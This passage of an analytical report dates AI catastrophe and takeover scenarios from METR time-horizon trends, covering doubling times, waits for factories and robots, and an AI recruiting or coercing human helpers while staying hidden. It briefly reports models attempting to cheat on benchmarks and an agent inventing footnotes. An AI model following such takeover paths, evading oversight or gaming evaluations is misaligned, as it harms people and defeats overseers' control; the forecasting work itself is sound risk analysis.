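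With persuasion, a conversation with a skilled negotiator may last no longer than one with a poor negotiator, and its length depends partly on the other person. The result is usually a matter of degree, such as how far someone's opinion moved, and there may be no pass mark. AISI has published large-scale experiments on persuasion by conversational AI in *Science*. Experiments like these can show whether AI persuades better than it did, or better than people do. A forecaster can compare the level of ability they find with what a scenario needs, but the experiments don't measure it in hours. The scenario may not need a high success rate, because an AI that fails with one person can often approach another.

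Running an organisation is even harder to place on the scale. A hiring decision may take an hour whether it is good or bad, and nobody finds out which for months. METR noted that its benchmarks barely covered the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The evidence consists of scattered trials, such as the vending machine and the party that agents mismanaged, and the judgement tasks METR added in November. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed those tasks, was not surprised that models did poorly on them, and thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

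METR's only long series for physical work came from a website that collects reports by Tesla drivers. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task, and assumed a constant risk of failure. The horizon is therefore the average time between takeovers multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. This measures reliability at a repeated short task. A ten-hour drive takes no more planning than a one-hour drive, so it isn't a long task the way debugging a complicated system is. The 20-month doubling time also describes only one company's cars, and METR thought Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead. Applying that doubling time to robots that assemble equipment or handle chemicals would be a mistake.

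### Dating a domain that lags

If a domain has a measured horizon that seems to be growing as fast as the software horizon, a forecaster can project it by dividing the software horizon by a fixed factor, the level offset. Like a constant benchmark gap, this offset delays every date by the same amount. For computer use, an offset of 40 to 100 means a delay of 21 to 27 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

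If a domain grows at its own rate, the trend-date formula needs that domain's doubling time as well as its present horizon. Suppose a domain is 50 times behind software, so that its 50% horizon is 48 minutes when software's is 40 hours, and a scenario requires a 167-hour task in that domain. Reaching that length takes 7.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the domain gets there in mid-2029, about two years after software does. At eight months per doubling, it gets there in early 2032.

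A separate doubling time for a domain is worth using only if enough models support it. AISI published two estimates of the doubling time for cyber operations three months apart, one of 8 months and one of 4.7 months. Over 7.7 doublings, they give dates 25 months apart, and later models exceeded both trends. With data from only a handful of models, it seems better to give one date at the software rate and another at the domain's own measured rate than to choose between them.

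If the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether AI succeeds at it, or if nobody has measured the relationship, forecasters shouldn't use the trend to date AI capabilities in that domain. METR's threshold of 0.25 for the slope is a reasonable cutoff. Near 50% success, an error of five percentage points in a model's score moves its horizon by a third of a doubling at a slope of 0.6, but by 1.4 doublings at the slope that the video scores imply. A date calculated from such a curve would mostly reflect noise. Forecasters can still report other evidence, such as how much AI helps novices, and treat capability in the domain as a condition that the trend can't date.

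### The slowest necessary domain

An agent can't carry out a scenario until it can do all the work the scenario requires. METR similarly argued that the date when AI research or the whole economy is automated will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. A forecaster should therefore estimate a date for each necessary part and use the latest one.

There is an exception if the AI can hire or persuade people to do a part that it can't do itself. That part then becomes possible when the AI can find suitable people, tell them what to do and judge whether they have done it properly. In symbols, if T with a subscript i is the date on which the AI could do part i itself, and P with the same subscript is the date on which it could get people to do it, the scenario's date is

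$$T_{\text{scenario}} = \max_i\,\min(T_i, P_i)$$

The next table applies this to an invented scenario with four parts. It starts from a 50% software horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a four-month doubling time. The one-hour starting horizon for driving is an assumption for the example.

| Part | Treatment | Date at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours of software work | Software trend | July 2027 |
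| 20 hours of computer work by sight | Software trend with a 40- to 100-fold offset | April to October 2028 |
| An eight-hour drive | 20-month doubling time from one hour | November 2031 |
| Skilled laboratory work | None | No date |

If the AI must do everything itself, the forecaster can't date the scenario and can say only that it should not come before November 2031. If the AI can hire a driver and a laboratory technician, that limit becomes 2028. If people can do the computer work too, it becomes July 2027, more than four years earlier than the driving date. The scenario might also not require the computer work, because an agent that can give commands to a program directly doesn't need to look at a screen.

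In this example the date depends more on what the AI can get people to do than on any of the measured horizons. Hiring and instructing people takes persuasion and management, the domains with no reliable horizon. People who work for the AI may also notice that something is wrong and refuse, or warn others. Their working hours, and the time it takes to build or deliver anything physical, add calendar time that the horizons don't include. A forecaster whose scenario includes laboratory or physical work should therefore give two dates, one assuming the AI can get people to do that work and one assuming it must do the work itself, and say so if the second can't be calculated.

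## Waiting, building and other calendar-time limits

The trend date is the earliest date on which an agent could do a scenario's tasks. The scenario would finish later than that, because calendar time, the elapsed time from start to finish, also includes waits for experiments, deliveries and other people. A simple formula separates waiting from work:

$$T = W + \frac{L}{s \times c}$$

T is the elapsed time, and W is the sum of the unavoidable sequential waits. L is the human working time, s is the agent's speed as a multiple of a person's, and c is the number of copies that can usefully work in parallel.

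Suppose a scenario requires 90 days of waiting and work that would take a person 2,000 hours, all of it serial, so extra copies of the agent don't help. An agent working around the clock at ten times human speed does the work in 200 hours, or about eight days, so the scenario takes 98 days. Making the agent another ten times faster cuts the work to 20 hours, but the total only falls to 91 days. A person working 40 hours a week would need 50 weeks plus the same 90 days, or about 440 days. However fast the agent is, it can't finish more than about five times sooner than that person.

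W includes only waits that can't overlap with other waits or work. If two deliveries can be in transit at once, only the longer one counts, and an agent that has other work to do during a wait loses less time.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. Progress would not speed up in proportion, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent λ below 1, so that multiplying research effort by n multiplies the rate of progress by only n to the power λ. If λ were 0.7, a million copies would speed up progress about 16,000-fold.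 That is still enough that W soon becomes the larger part of T for any work that divides well.

### Laboratories, factories and robots

If a culture takes two weeks to grow, a cleverer experimenter cannot speed it up. Ten such experiments, each designed from the results of the last, take 20 weeks. An agent could reduce the number of rounds by testing many variants at once, but it could not shorten a round. Chan and colleagues think that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run scientific experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. They give no durations for these, so a forecaster has to find them case by case.

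According to Chan and colleagues, developers can put improved software back to work almost immediately, but better hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Public opposition can delay or stop construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites The Economist's reporting that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

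The longest waits would come in a scenario where AI no longer needed people at all. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon "self-sufficient AI" could arrive, meaning AI systems that could run the mines, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, and keep growing, if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

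Lee's main evidence is how slowly machines spread even after they work. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots were carrying lunches along the pavement. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back, since the hardware, essentially a box on wheels, needed no breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving technology now basically works, but he still expects it to take years to build enough cars and get regulatory approval before most taxis are driverless.

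Reliability also came slowly. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. That improvement means cutting the failure rate a hundredfold, or halving it 6.6 times, which would take 11 years at the 20-month doubling time METR found for Tesla's cars. Tesla's rate may not apply to Waymo, but the result is a reason not to assume that machines in the physical world will improve as fast as software agents.

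For humanoid robots, Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the abilities of a human body and 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable machines. Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that what the robots lack is probably better brains. She asked whether, if production doubled every year, one should extrapolate that. Starting from 10,000 a year, the total would pass one million in about seven years, 100 million in about 13 and a billion in about 17, if none wore out. So annual doubling gives roughly Lee's range if hundreds of millions of robots are needed, and roughly Cotra's if a few million are, which is about what she thinks a reasonably sized AI population would need.

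Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether anyone would have written down the necessary knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the world's chip factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on much of this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that more general systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Each trial on a real production line would still take time.

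A scenario might not need full self-sufficiency. Lee accepts that AI could direct willing people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra finds thousands plausible. She guesses that the present AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to measure how fast that number falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, she argues, a few coerced or willing helpers could be enough. A forecaster who accepts her figure can replace a wait of a decade or more for robots with the time it takes to find and instruct those people.

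### Waiting for other people

There is much less evidence on how long it takes to gain people's trust or a position of responsibility than on robots, but the formula still shows how waiting limits speed. If a task requires 20 exchanges with one person who takes a working day to answer each, it takes about four weeks whether the agent writes its replies in an hour or a second. If any of 20 people would do, copies of the agent could approach them all at once, which improves the odds of success but doesn't make any one person respond faster. Working faster doesn't shorten formal delays such as a three-month probation period either.

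Waiting for people probably already slows AI research. Infobae reports that staff told METR that AI mainly assists research at Anthropic and makes few fully autonomous contributions. An agent that works at ten times human speed and needs a decision after doing what would take a person ten hours will stop after each hour of work. If a researcher takes an hour to answer, the agent's overall speed halves, and if the answer comes the next morning, it falls much further. An agent pursuing its own goals wouldn't wait for approval, so the working time in a catastrophe scenario could shrink faster than experience inside companies suggests.

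Slow human responses can also help the agent. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At a four-month doubling time, the best model's time horizon grows by more than half in that period. Governments usually take longer than 11 weeks to pass a law.

### Whether computing power holds back AI research

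The dispute over waiting matters most for AI research automation, because a scenario that begins with AI speeding up its own development assumes that more and faster researchers will produce progress. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated, in a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite, that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

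Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They combined research labour L and research computing power K into one quantity of research effort:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight γ sets how much computing power counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and better-designed experiments can make up for running fewer of them. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power.

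With equal weights and computing power fixed, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies research effort by about 35 if σ is 2.58. If σ is 0.5, effort just under doubles, and no amount of labour could more than double it. In that case, if AI made researchers ten times as fast, which is METR's precursor, the company's research effort would rise only 1.8-fold.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing power and labour are substitutes, companies should have bought much more computing power per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The companies did, and the estimate was 2.58. In a second model, they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. As the models grew, the cost of such experiments rose faster than wages,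 and the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. If the first model were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second estimate relies on the assumption that research used a third as much computing power as training in every company and every year, a ratio Whitfill and Wu took from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

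The disagreement is over whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research could improve the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that improvements to the first stage of training cut the computing power needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly in bigger models, automated researchers would run out of gains once computing power stopped growing. Alternatively, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because companies were scaling up, and would otherwise have found different ones.

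A second argument about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration does not use σ. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort sustains a doubling of efficiency. They estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which requires research productivity to rise by about 15% per point.

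Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. They base this on the fourfold speed-up from AI that Anthropic staff reported and on the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

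The gap between the 9% estimate and the 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a return to research effort of 1, but Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9. If the two groups measure the same quantity, the threshold falls to between 8% and 13%, and the 9% estimate might already pass it. The Indian Express describes polls in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model were less than 4.5 points better, though METR considers such polls very weak evidence.

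Chan and colleagues calculate that, at returns of 1.2 to 1.9, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 18 months if nothing else got in the way. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, but a training run can take three months or more. If every new generation of models needed one, a developer could train at most four generations a year in sequence. That would limit the number of generations but not how much each improves on the last. A developer can also keep improving a model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to shorten the run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can help.

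The newest evidence favours the view that calendar-time limits will slow AI research only weakly. METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident in that finding. thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. It seems reasonable to expect AI to keep speeding up research for a year or so, and to treat a tenfold acceleration as a separate, uncertain event that might not follow quickly from automation.

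### Slow feedback and the measured horizon

Waiting also affects how good agents become at a task. Suppose an agent needs 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, each building on the last. If every attempt gives a result within a minute, the 100 rounds take less than two hours. If results take 30 days, the rounds take more than eight years, however many copies of the agent attempt the task in each round. Developers can train agents in simulations instead, but only where they know enough to build accurate ones.

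Cunningham and colleagues expect this difference to produce "growth spurts". AI will probably help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and less where checking takes many, such as designing a new kind of network. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts one's use to zero, total efficiency doubles and then stops improving until AI speeds up the other. They also think "narrow" abilities, the ones useful for improving algorithms, are more likely to accelerate in the near term than "broad" abilities. There could be breakthroughs in mathematics while messier fields progress slowly.

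Time horizons are therefore likely to overstate ability on slow-feedback work. Agents can finish METR's whole suite in about a day, so a 40-hour horizon there doesn't show whether an agent can design an experiment whose result arrives in a month, or choose well when it gets only three tries a year. If an agent's horizon on such work were ten times shorter, the date would move later by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at a four-month doubling time. This correction overlaps with the benchmark gap, so a forecaster whose gap already comes from slow, hard-to-score work would double-count by applying both.

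### What a long wait requires of an agent

Waiting can add working time, because someone has to check on progress, notice late deliveries or price changes, and revise the plan. Fifteen minutes a day over a 90-day wait comes to about 22 hours. This work amounts to 90 short tasks if good notes let a fresh copy of the AI take over each morning. It is closer to one 22-hour task if judging each day's news depends on having followed events for weeks, and in a scenario made of small parts, that could become the longest indivisible task.

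Agents seem better at routine monitoring than at this kind of adjustment. In settings with no opponent, OpenAI's agents did better at monitoring training runs than at any other kind of research work the company reported, while the agents that tried to stock a vending machine made catastrophic errors.

Risk also builds up during a wait. With a 1% chance each day that something ends the attempt, the chance of getting through 90 days is 40%, and with a 0.1% chance it is 91%. Mandiant's figures for computer intrusions in 2025 imply that between 12% and 50% of those detected had lasted past day 90. For a scenario that must stay hidden for months, a 12% to 50% chance of doing so could lower the overall chance of success more than any difficulty in the work itself. A faster agent gains little, because the risk comes from the waiting time W.

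### When waiting changes the date

The table adds different waits to the same 2,000 hours of serial work, done at ten times human speed. The wait for the training run comes from Chan and colleagues, and the wait for robots is based on the annual doubling above. The other waits are illustrative.

| What the scenario waits for | Length of wait | Total elapsed time | Horizon doublings in that time, at four months each |
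|---|---|---|---|
| Only other computers | 5 days | 2 weeks | 0.1 |
| One large training run | 90 days | 98 days | 0.8 |
| A position of trust | 6 months | About 6 months | 1.6 |
| A new factory or data centre | 3 years | 3 years | 9 |
| 100 million robots | 13 years | 13 years | 40 |

For work that stays inside computer networks, waiting is negligible next to the other uncertainties, since the choice of doubling time alone moved the date for 2,000-hour tasks by 20 months. A training run or a few months spent winning trust shifts the date about as much as misjudging the required horizon by a factor of two or three. If a scenario needs new factories or a robot workforce, the time needed to build them affects the date more than the horizon does. A forecaster could then be wrong about the horizon by a factor of 30, and the forecast finishing date would still shift by less than the length of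 one construction project.

Adding the whole wait to the trend date can exaggerate the delay, because some of the wait may pass before that date. Each task can start on its own trend date or when the steps before it are finished, whichever is later. Suppose a scenario begins in November 2026 with a 20-hour task that agents can already do, continues with a six-month delivery, and ends with a 167-hour task. The delivery arrives in May 2027. If agents can do 40-hour tasks in November 2026 and that length doubles every four months, they reach 167 hours in July 2027, so the delivery doesn't delay the last task. A two-year delivery would delay it until November 2028, well over a year after agents became able to do it.

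Companies are already building data centres and robots for commercial reasons, and Cotra's 10-year estimate assumes that they will keep automating chip production because it is profitable. An AI that gained control of existing infrastructure would skip most of the construction time, so the forecaster needs to consider what will exist by the trend date as well as what the scenario requires.

The amount of construction a scenario requires also depends on the event it ends with. Cotra thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, and expects self-sufficiency to come late. An AI could escape human control, or a company could lose oversight of its own research, long before that and with hardly any building. Loss of control and extinction therefore need separate dates, perhaps a decade apart on Lee's view of robotics.

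Waits do not always favour the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues note that attack and defence could both move at AI speed in digital fields such as cybersecurity. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time.

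## How earlier dates read from the trend turned out

METR published its first trend in March 2025, so there are less than two years of forecasts to check. None of the catastrophe dates has arrived, so only the forecasts of task length can be checked, and most of those predicted slower growth than occurred.

### The projection for month-long tasks

In its 2025 paper, METR projected that the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. A simple version of the calculation starts from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024. Reaching 167 hours takes about eight doublings of 218 days each, or 4.8 years, which gives autumn 2029. METR also fitted a separate trend to the models of 2024 and 2025, which put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. METR had much less confidence in this trend because it covered only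 six models.

The faster trend has been more accurate so far. If the best horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach 167 hours in July 2027, more than two years before METR's central estimate. Even at the slowest doubling time METR has published since, 196 days, it would reach 167 hours in December 2027.

Some of this shift comes from METR's change of tasks in January 2026. Starting again from o1's 39 minutes, the 165-day doubling time that METR found on its old tasks for models since 2023 gives a date of July 2028, and the 131-day doubling time it found on the new tasks gives October 2027. So the faster growth moved the date about 14 months earlier, which was enough on its own to put it before METR's range. The new tasks moved it another nine months.

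The range was too narrow because it covered only measurement error. METR perturbed its data 10,000 times for each of several sources of noise, such as the limited number of tasks and the spread in human times, and recorded how much the date moved. This gave an 80% interval about two years wide. METR warned that most of its uncertainty was about whether the results apply to real work and whether the growth rate would change, neither of which the interval covered. It thought that training models to act as agents was more likely to speed up the trend than to slow it down.

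In 2025, the AI Futures Project extrapolated METR's 80% chart at seven months per doubling, which gave day-long horizons in 2028, week-long ones in 2030 and year-long ones around 2035. It presented these dates as what the official figure implied, and its own forecasts were earlier. The best models' 80% horizon is now probably seven to ten hours, about a working day, so the first of these dates was more than a year too late.

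### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Late in 2025, when the longest horizon METR had reported was 2 hours 42 minutes, METR staff answered an informal poll about the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Those figures imply a median a little above 20 hours, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months. A doubling every seven months, the pace between o3 and OpenAI's latest model at the time, would have given about ten hours. Even the staff's forecast was too low if the work-week horizon that Faisal relayed for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is right. Only 12 people answered the 16-hour question and ten the 32-hour one. They also gave around a 40% chance that there would be no clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

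On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model's time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised that to 24 in case progress had recently sped up. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

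She gave little weight to the 12-hour figure because its interval was so wide, and looked instead at the individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She also cited agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's. To reach that from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have to double at least every three and a half months. At the pace Faisal relayed, a 40-hour horizon in late November would grow to only about 50 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast was therefore too low, though the outcome is close to its 80th percentile, and her March forecast is probably too high by about a factor of two.

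Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) forecast that AI would do tasks of roughly one day at 50% success by December. It put METR's trend at about two doublings a year, which would raise Opus 4.5's time horizon from five hours to about 20. That forecast was also too slow, even if "one day" meant 24 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted the 80% horizon for the end of 2026. The best measured value had nearly reached that forecast by 8 May, almost eight months early, just after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. So forecasters underestimated progress at both success rates.

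In 2025, Clymer and colleagues used METR's trend to project that agents would complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. This was about right, as agents reached a work-week horizon perhaps two or three months earlier.

### Forecasts of the horizon that ran too fast

In mid-2025 there was also a case for expecting much faster progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes how much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might have produced a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Training runs had grown, but none had produced a very large jump. METR first measured a horizon above eight hours about six months later, with Opus 4.6.

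The scenario *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. In August 2025, commenters on tdo's thread compared the scenario's curve with GPT-5. One read the curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model would close the eightfold gap that year. No model did; Opus 4.5, released in November, had 27 minutes. Another commenter compared SWE-bench scores with the scenario's prediction of 85% by the end of August. The best score had risen from about 64% at the scenario's publication to 75%, roughly half the predicted gain.

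Mythos Preview reached four hours in the spring of 2026, so a gap that looked like three doublings in December had mostly closed within about five months. It has since widened again. Naam reads the fast scenario in the 2025 chart as predicting that models would be doing months-long tasks by now. If that means at least 167 hours, the best models' 80% horizon is at least four doublings short, which is at least 16 months behind if the horizon doubles every four months.

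The AI Futures Project's own latest comparison reaches the opposite result because it measures a different quantity, how much AI speeds up AI progress. On that measure, Lifland and colleagues put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The lead depends on a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which they derived from METR's findings at Anthropic by raising METR's twofold pace to the power 0.8, AI's share of the acceleration. The same conversion gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range, and at 1.2 the lead would shrink and might disappear.

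If both comparisons are right, AI began to speed up research at a much shorter horizon than the scenario assumed. A forecaster who waited for AI to reach the scenario's horizons would then have expected the speedup too late, even though the scenario's dates for horizons were too early.

| Forecast | Made | Doubling time assumed | Prediction | Outcome by November 2026 | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
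| METR, long-run trend | March 2025 | 7 months | 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031 | On course for mid-2027 | Growth sped up, and METR changed its tasks |
| METR, recent trend | March 2025 | 3 to 5 months | Even odds of 167 hours falling in 2027 or early 2028 | On course | None so far |
| AI Futures Project, from METR's trend | 2025 | 7 months | Day-long tasks at 80% in 2028 | Probably 7 to 10 hours | Growth sped up |
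| *AI 2027*, as a commenter read it | 2025 | Shrinking | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | 27 minutes, then 4 hours in spring 2026 | Acceleration expected too early |
| Fast case described by ryan_greenblatt | 2025 | Not stated | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Larger training runs brought no large jump |
| METR staff poll | Late 2025 | About 4.5 months (implied) | Median a little above 20 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Recent slow pace given too much weight |
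| Cotra | January 2026 | About 6 months | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Reliance on the long-run trend |
| Epoch AI | February 2026 | About 6 months | About a day at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Reliance on the long-run trend |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | 3.5 months or less (implied) | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours | Probably too large a correction |

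The labels "too much weight" and "too large a correction" are inferred from the numbers, not from explanations the forecasters gave. The slow forecasts were all wrong because of one event, the faster growth that began around 2024, and most of the forecasters were looking at the same chart, so their errors aren't independent.

### Which doubling time would have worked

METR's January doubling times can also be checked against its November 2026 update. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and the update came 361 days after its release. Over that time, the horizon would have grown to 19 hours at 196 days per doubling, 36 hours at 131 days, and 89 hours at 89 days. The middle rate came closest to the November figure of 40 hours. The fastest, fitted only to models since 2024, would have predicted more than twice that figure.

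This is only weak evidence for a doubling time of about four months, because it starts from one model. At 131 days per doubling, extrapolating from the two ends of Opus 4.5's confidence interval gives task lengths of 19 and 82 hours.

The outcome is uncertain too. The 40-hour figure comes from a press account of a work-week horizon, and METR changed its suite again to measure it. METR's March correction, of up to 20%, amounts to over a month of progress at a four-month doubling time. How cheating is scored matters much more. If METR (2026) had counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts as successes, Cotra's guess of over 100 hours by December would have come true in June, and METR's upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models in April would soon have looked far too low.

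### Forecasts of real-world ability

Even the slow forecasts may have been too fast for real work. Extending METR's long-run trend from o1's 39 minutes gives a 50% horizon of about six hours for October 2026, which was more than two doublings too low on the benchmark. But the success rates that OpenAI reported for that month imply a 50% horizon of only about 2.2 hours on its own research tasks, more than one doubling below the forecast.

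But if outsiders would need five times as long as OpenAI's own researchers, the horizon is 11 hours on METR's scale, and the forecast was too slow.

Naam judges *AI 2027* more harshly, putting its miss at a hundredfold, but he grants that it used METR's scale and warned of a possible gap between the benchmark and real work. His single ratio therefore combines the effect of the curve it drew with the size of that gap.

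Alongside its forecast of a one-day horizon, Epoch AI gave odds that AI would succeed at three of its own staff's tasks by the end of 2026, which allows a useful comparison between the two kinds of forecast. The odds were 10% for rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model, 5% for writing a publishable article from supplied data, and 10% for moving a finished article onto two websites. Moving the article takes a person about two hours, far less than the one-day horizon, but an agent that tried it copied the main text and invented the footnotes. Rebuilding the interface would take a person several days, so the benchmark trend alone would have made success less likely but still plausible.

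These forecasts resolve in December. If AI fails at all three, the low odds will have been reasonable even though the horizon forecast was too slow.

### The step from horizon to danger

All these checks test the doubling time, and a few also test how well the benchmark represents real work. None tests whether an agent with the required horizon could carry out a catastrophe scenario. Nobody has seen such a scenario attempted, and most published analyses require horizons that are still months or years away.

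The forecast that has come closest to being tested is about research automation. In the 2025 paper, METR thought it likely that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the time to a one-month horizon. By October 2026 horizons had reached roughly that length, and METR found a twofold AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic. As far as outsiders can tell from the redacted report, the forecast was about right, though an acceleration of that size is far short of a takeover.

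The longest required horizons might never be tested. Like Ngo, Cotra thinks long projects usually divide into parts, and she doubts that the measure still makes sense for tasks of several weeks. But dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers has proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. If METR switched to such a measure, nobody would learn whether 2,000 hours on the present scale was the right requirement.

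According to Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He gave no numerical probability, so an uneventful spring in 2027 would be weak evidence of whether he was wrong.

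## A worked example from scenario to range of dates

Take an invented scenario that consists of about 10,000 hours of software work, all of it inside computer networks. Its longest indivisible task probably takes a low-context expert about 167 hours, and an agent that fails at it may not get a second attempt. Nothing else about the scenario enters the arithmetic, because every correction to the trend date adds either a number of doublings or some calendar time:

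$$\text{date} = S + D\left[\log_2\frac{L}{H_{50}} + \log_2 r + \log_2 G\right] + W$$

- S is the start, the date that goes with the present horizon.
- D is the doubling time.
- L is the length of the longest indivisible task, in a low-context expert's hours.
- H₅₀ is the present 50% horizon on METR's tasks.
- r is the success-rate factor, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the horizon at the success rate the task requires. It is 1 at 50% and about 4 at 80%.
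- G is the benchmark gap at that same success rate, without any part of it that the choice of low-context hours already covers.
- W is the waiting that the work can't overlap.

The agent needs a 50% horizon of L × r × G hours on METR's scale, so the logarithms of L, r and G add. The formula omits the agent's running time, which would be days for most tasks.

### Three readings of the same scenario

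Forecasters who accept this description can still disagree about the inputs. A lenient forecaster might think that the long task splits into week-long pieces, that the agent can retry, and that METR's tasks represent the work well. A middle forecaster keeps the 167 hours and requires 80% success. A strict one thinks that directing the whole effort is a year-long task, and applies the full 33-fold gap Naam found between benchmark projections and OpenAI's internal work.

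The table uses a four-month doubling time and no waiting for all three. Its two starting points are 16 hours in mid-March 2026, which is roughly METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and 40 hours in November 2026.

| Reading | Longest task | Success rate | Gap | From 16 hours, March 2026 | From 40 hours, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 hours | 50% | 1 | 1.3 doublings, 5 months: August 2026 | None: already reached |
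| Middle | 167 hours | 80% | 1 | 5.4 doublings, 22 months: January 2028 | 4.1 doublings, 16 months: March 2028 |
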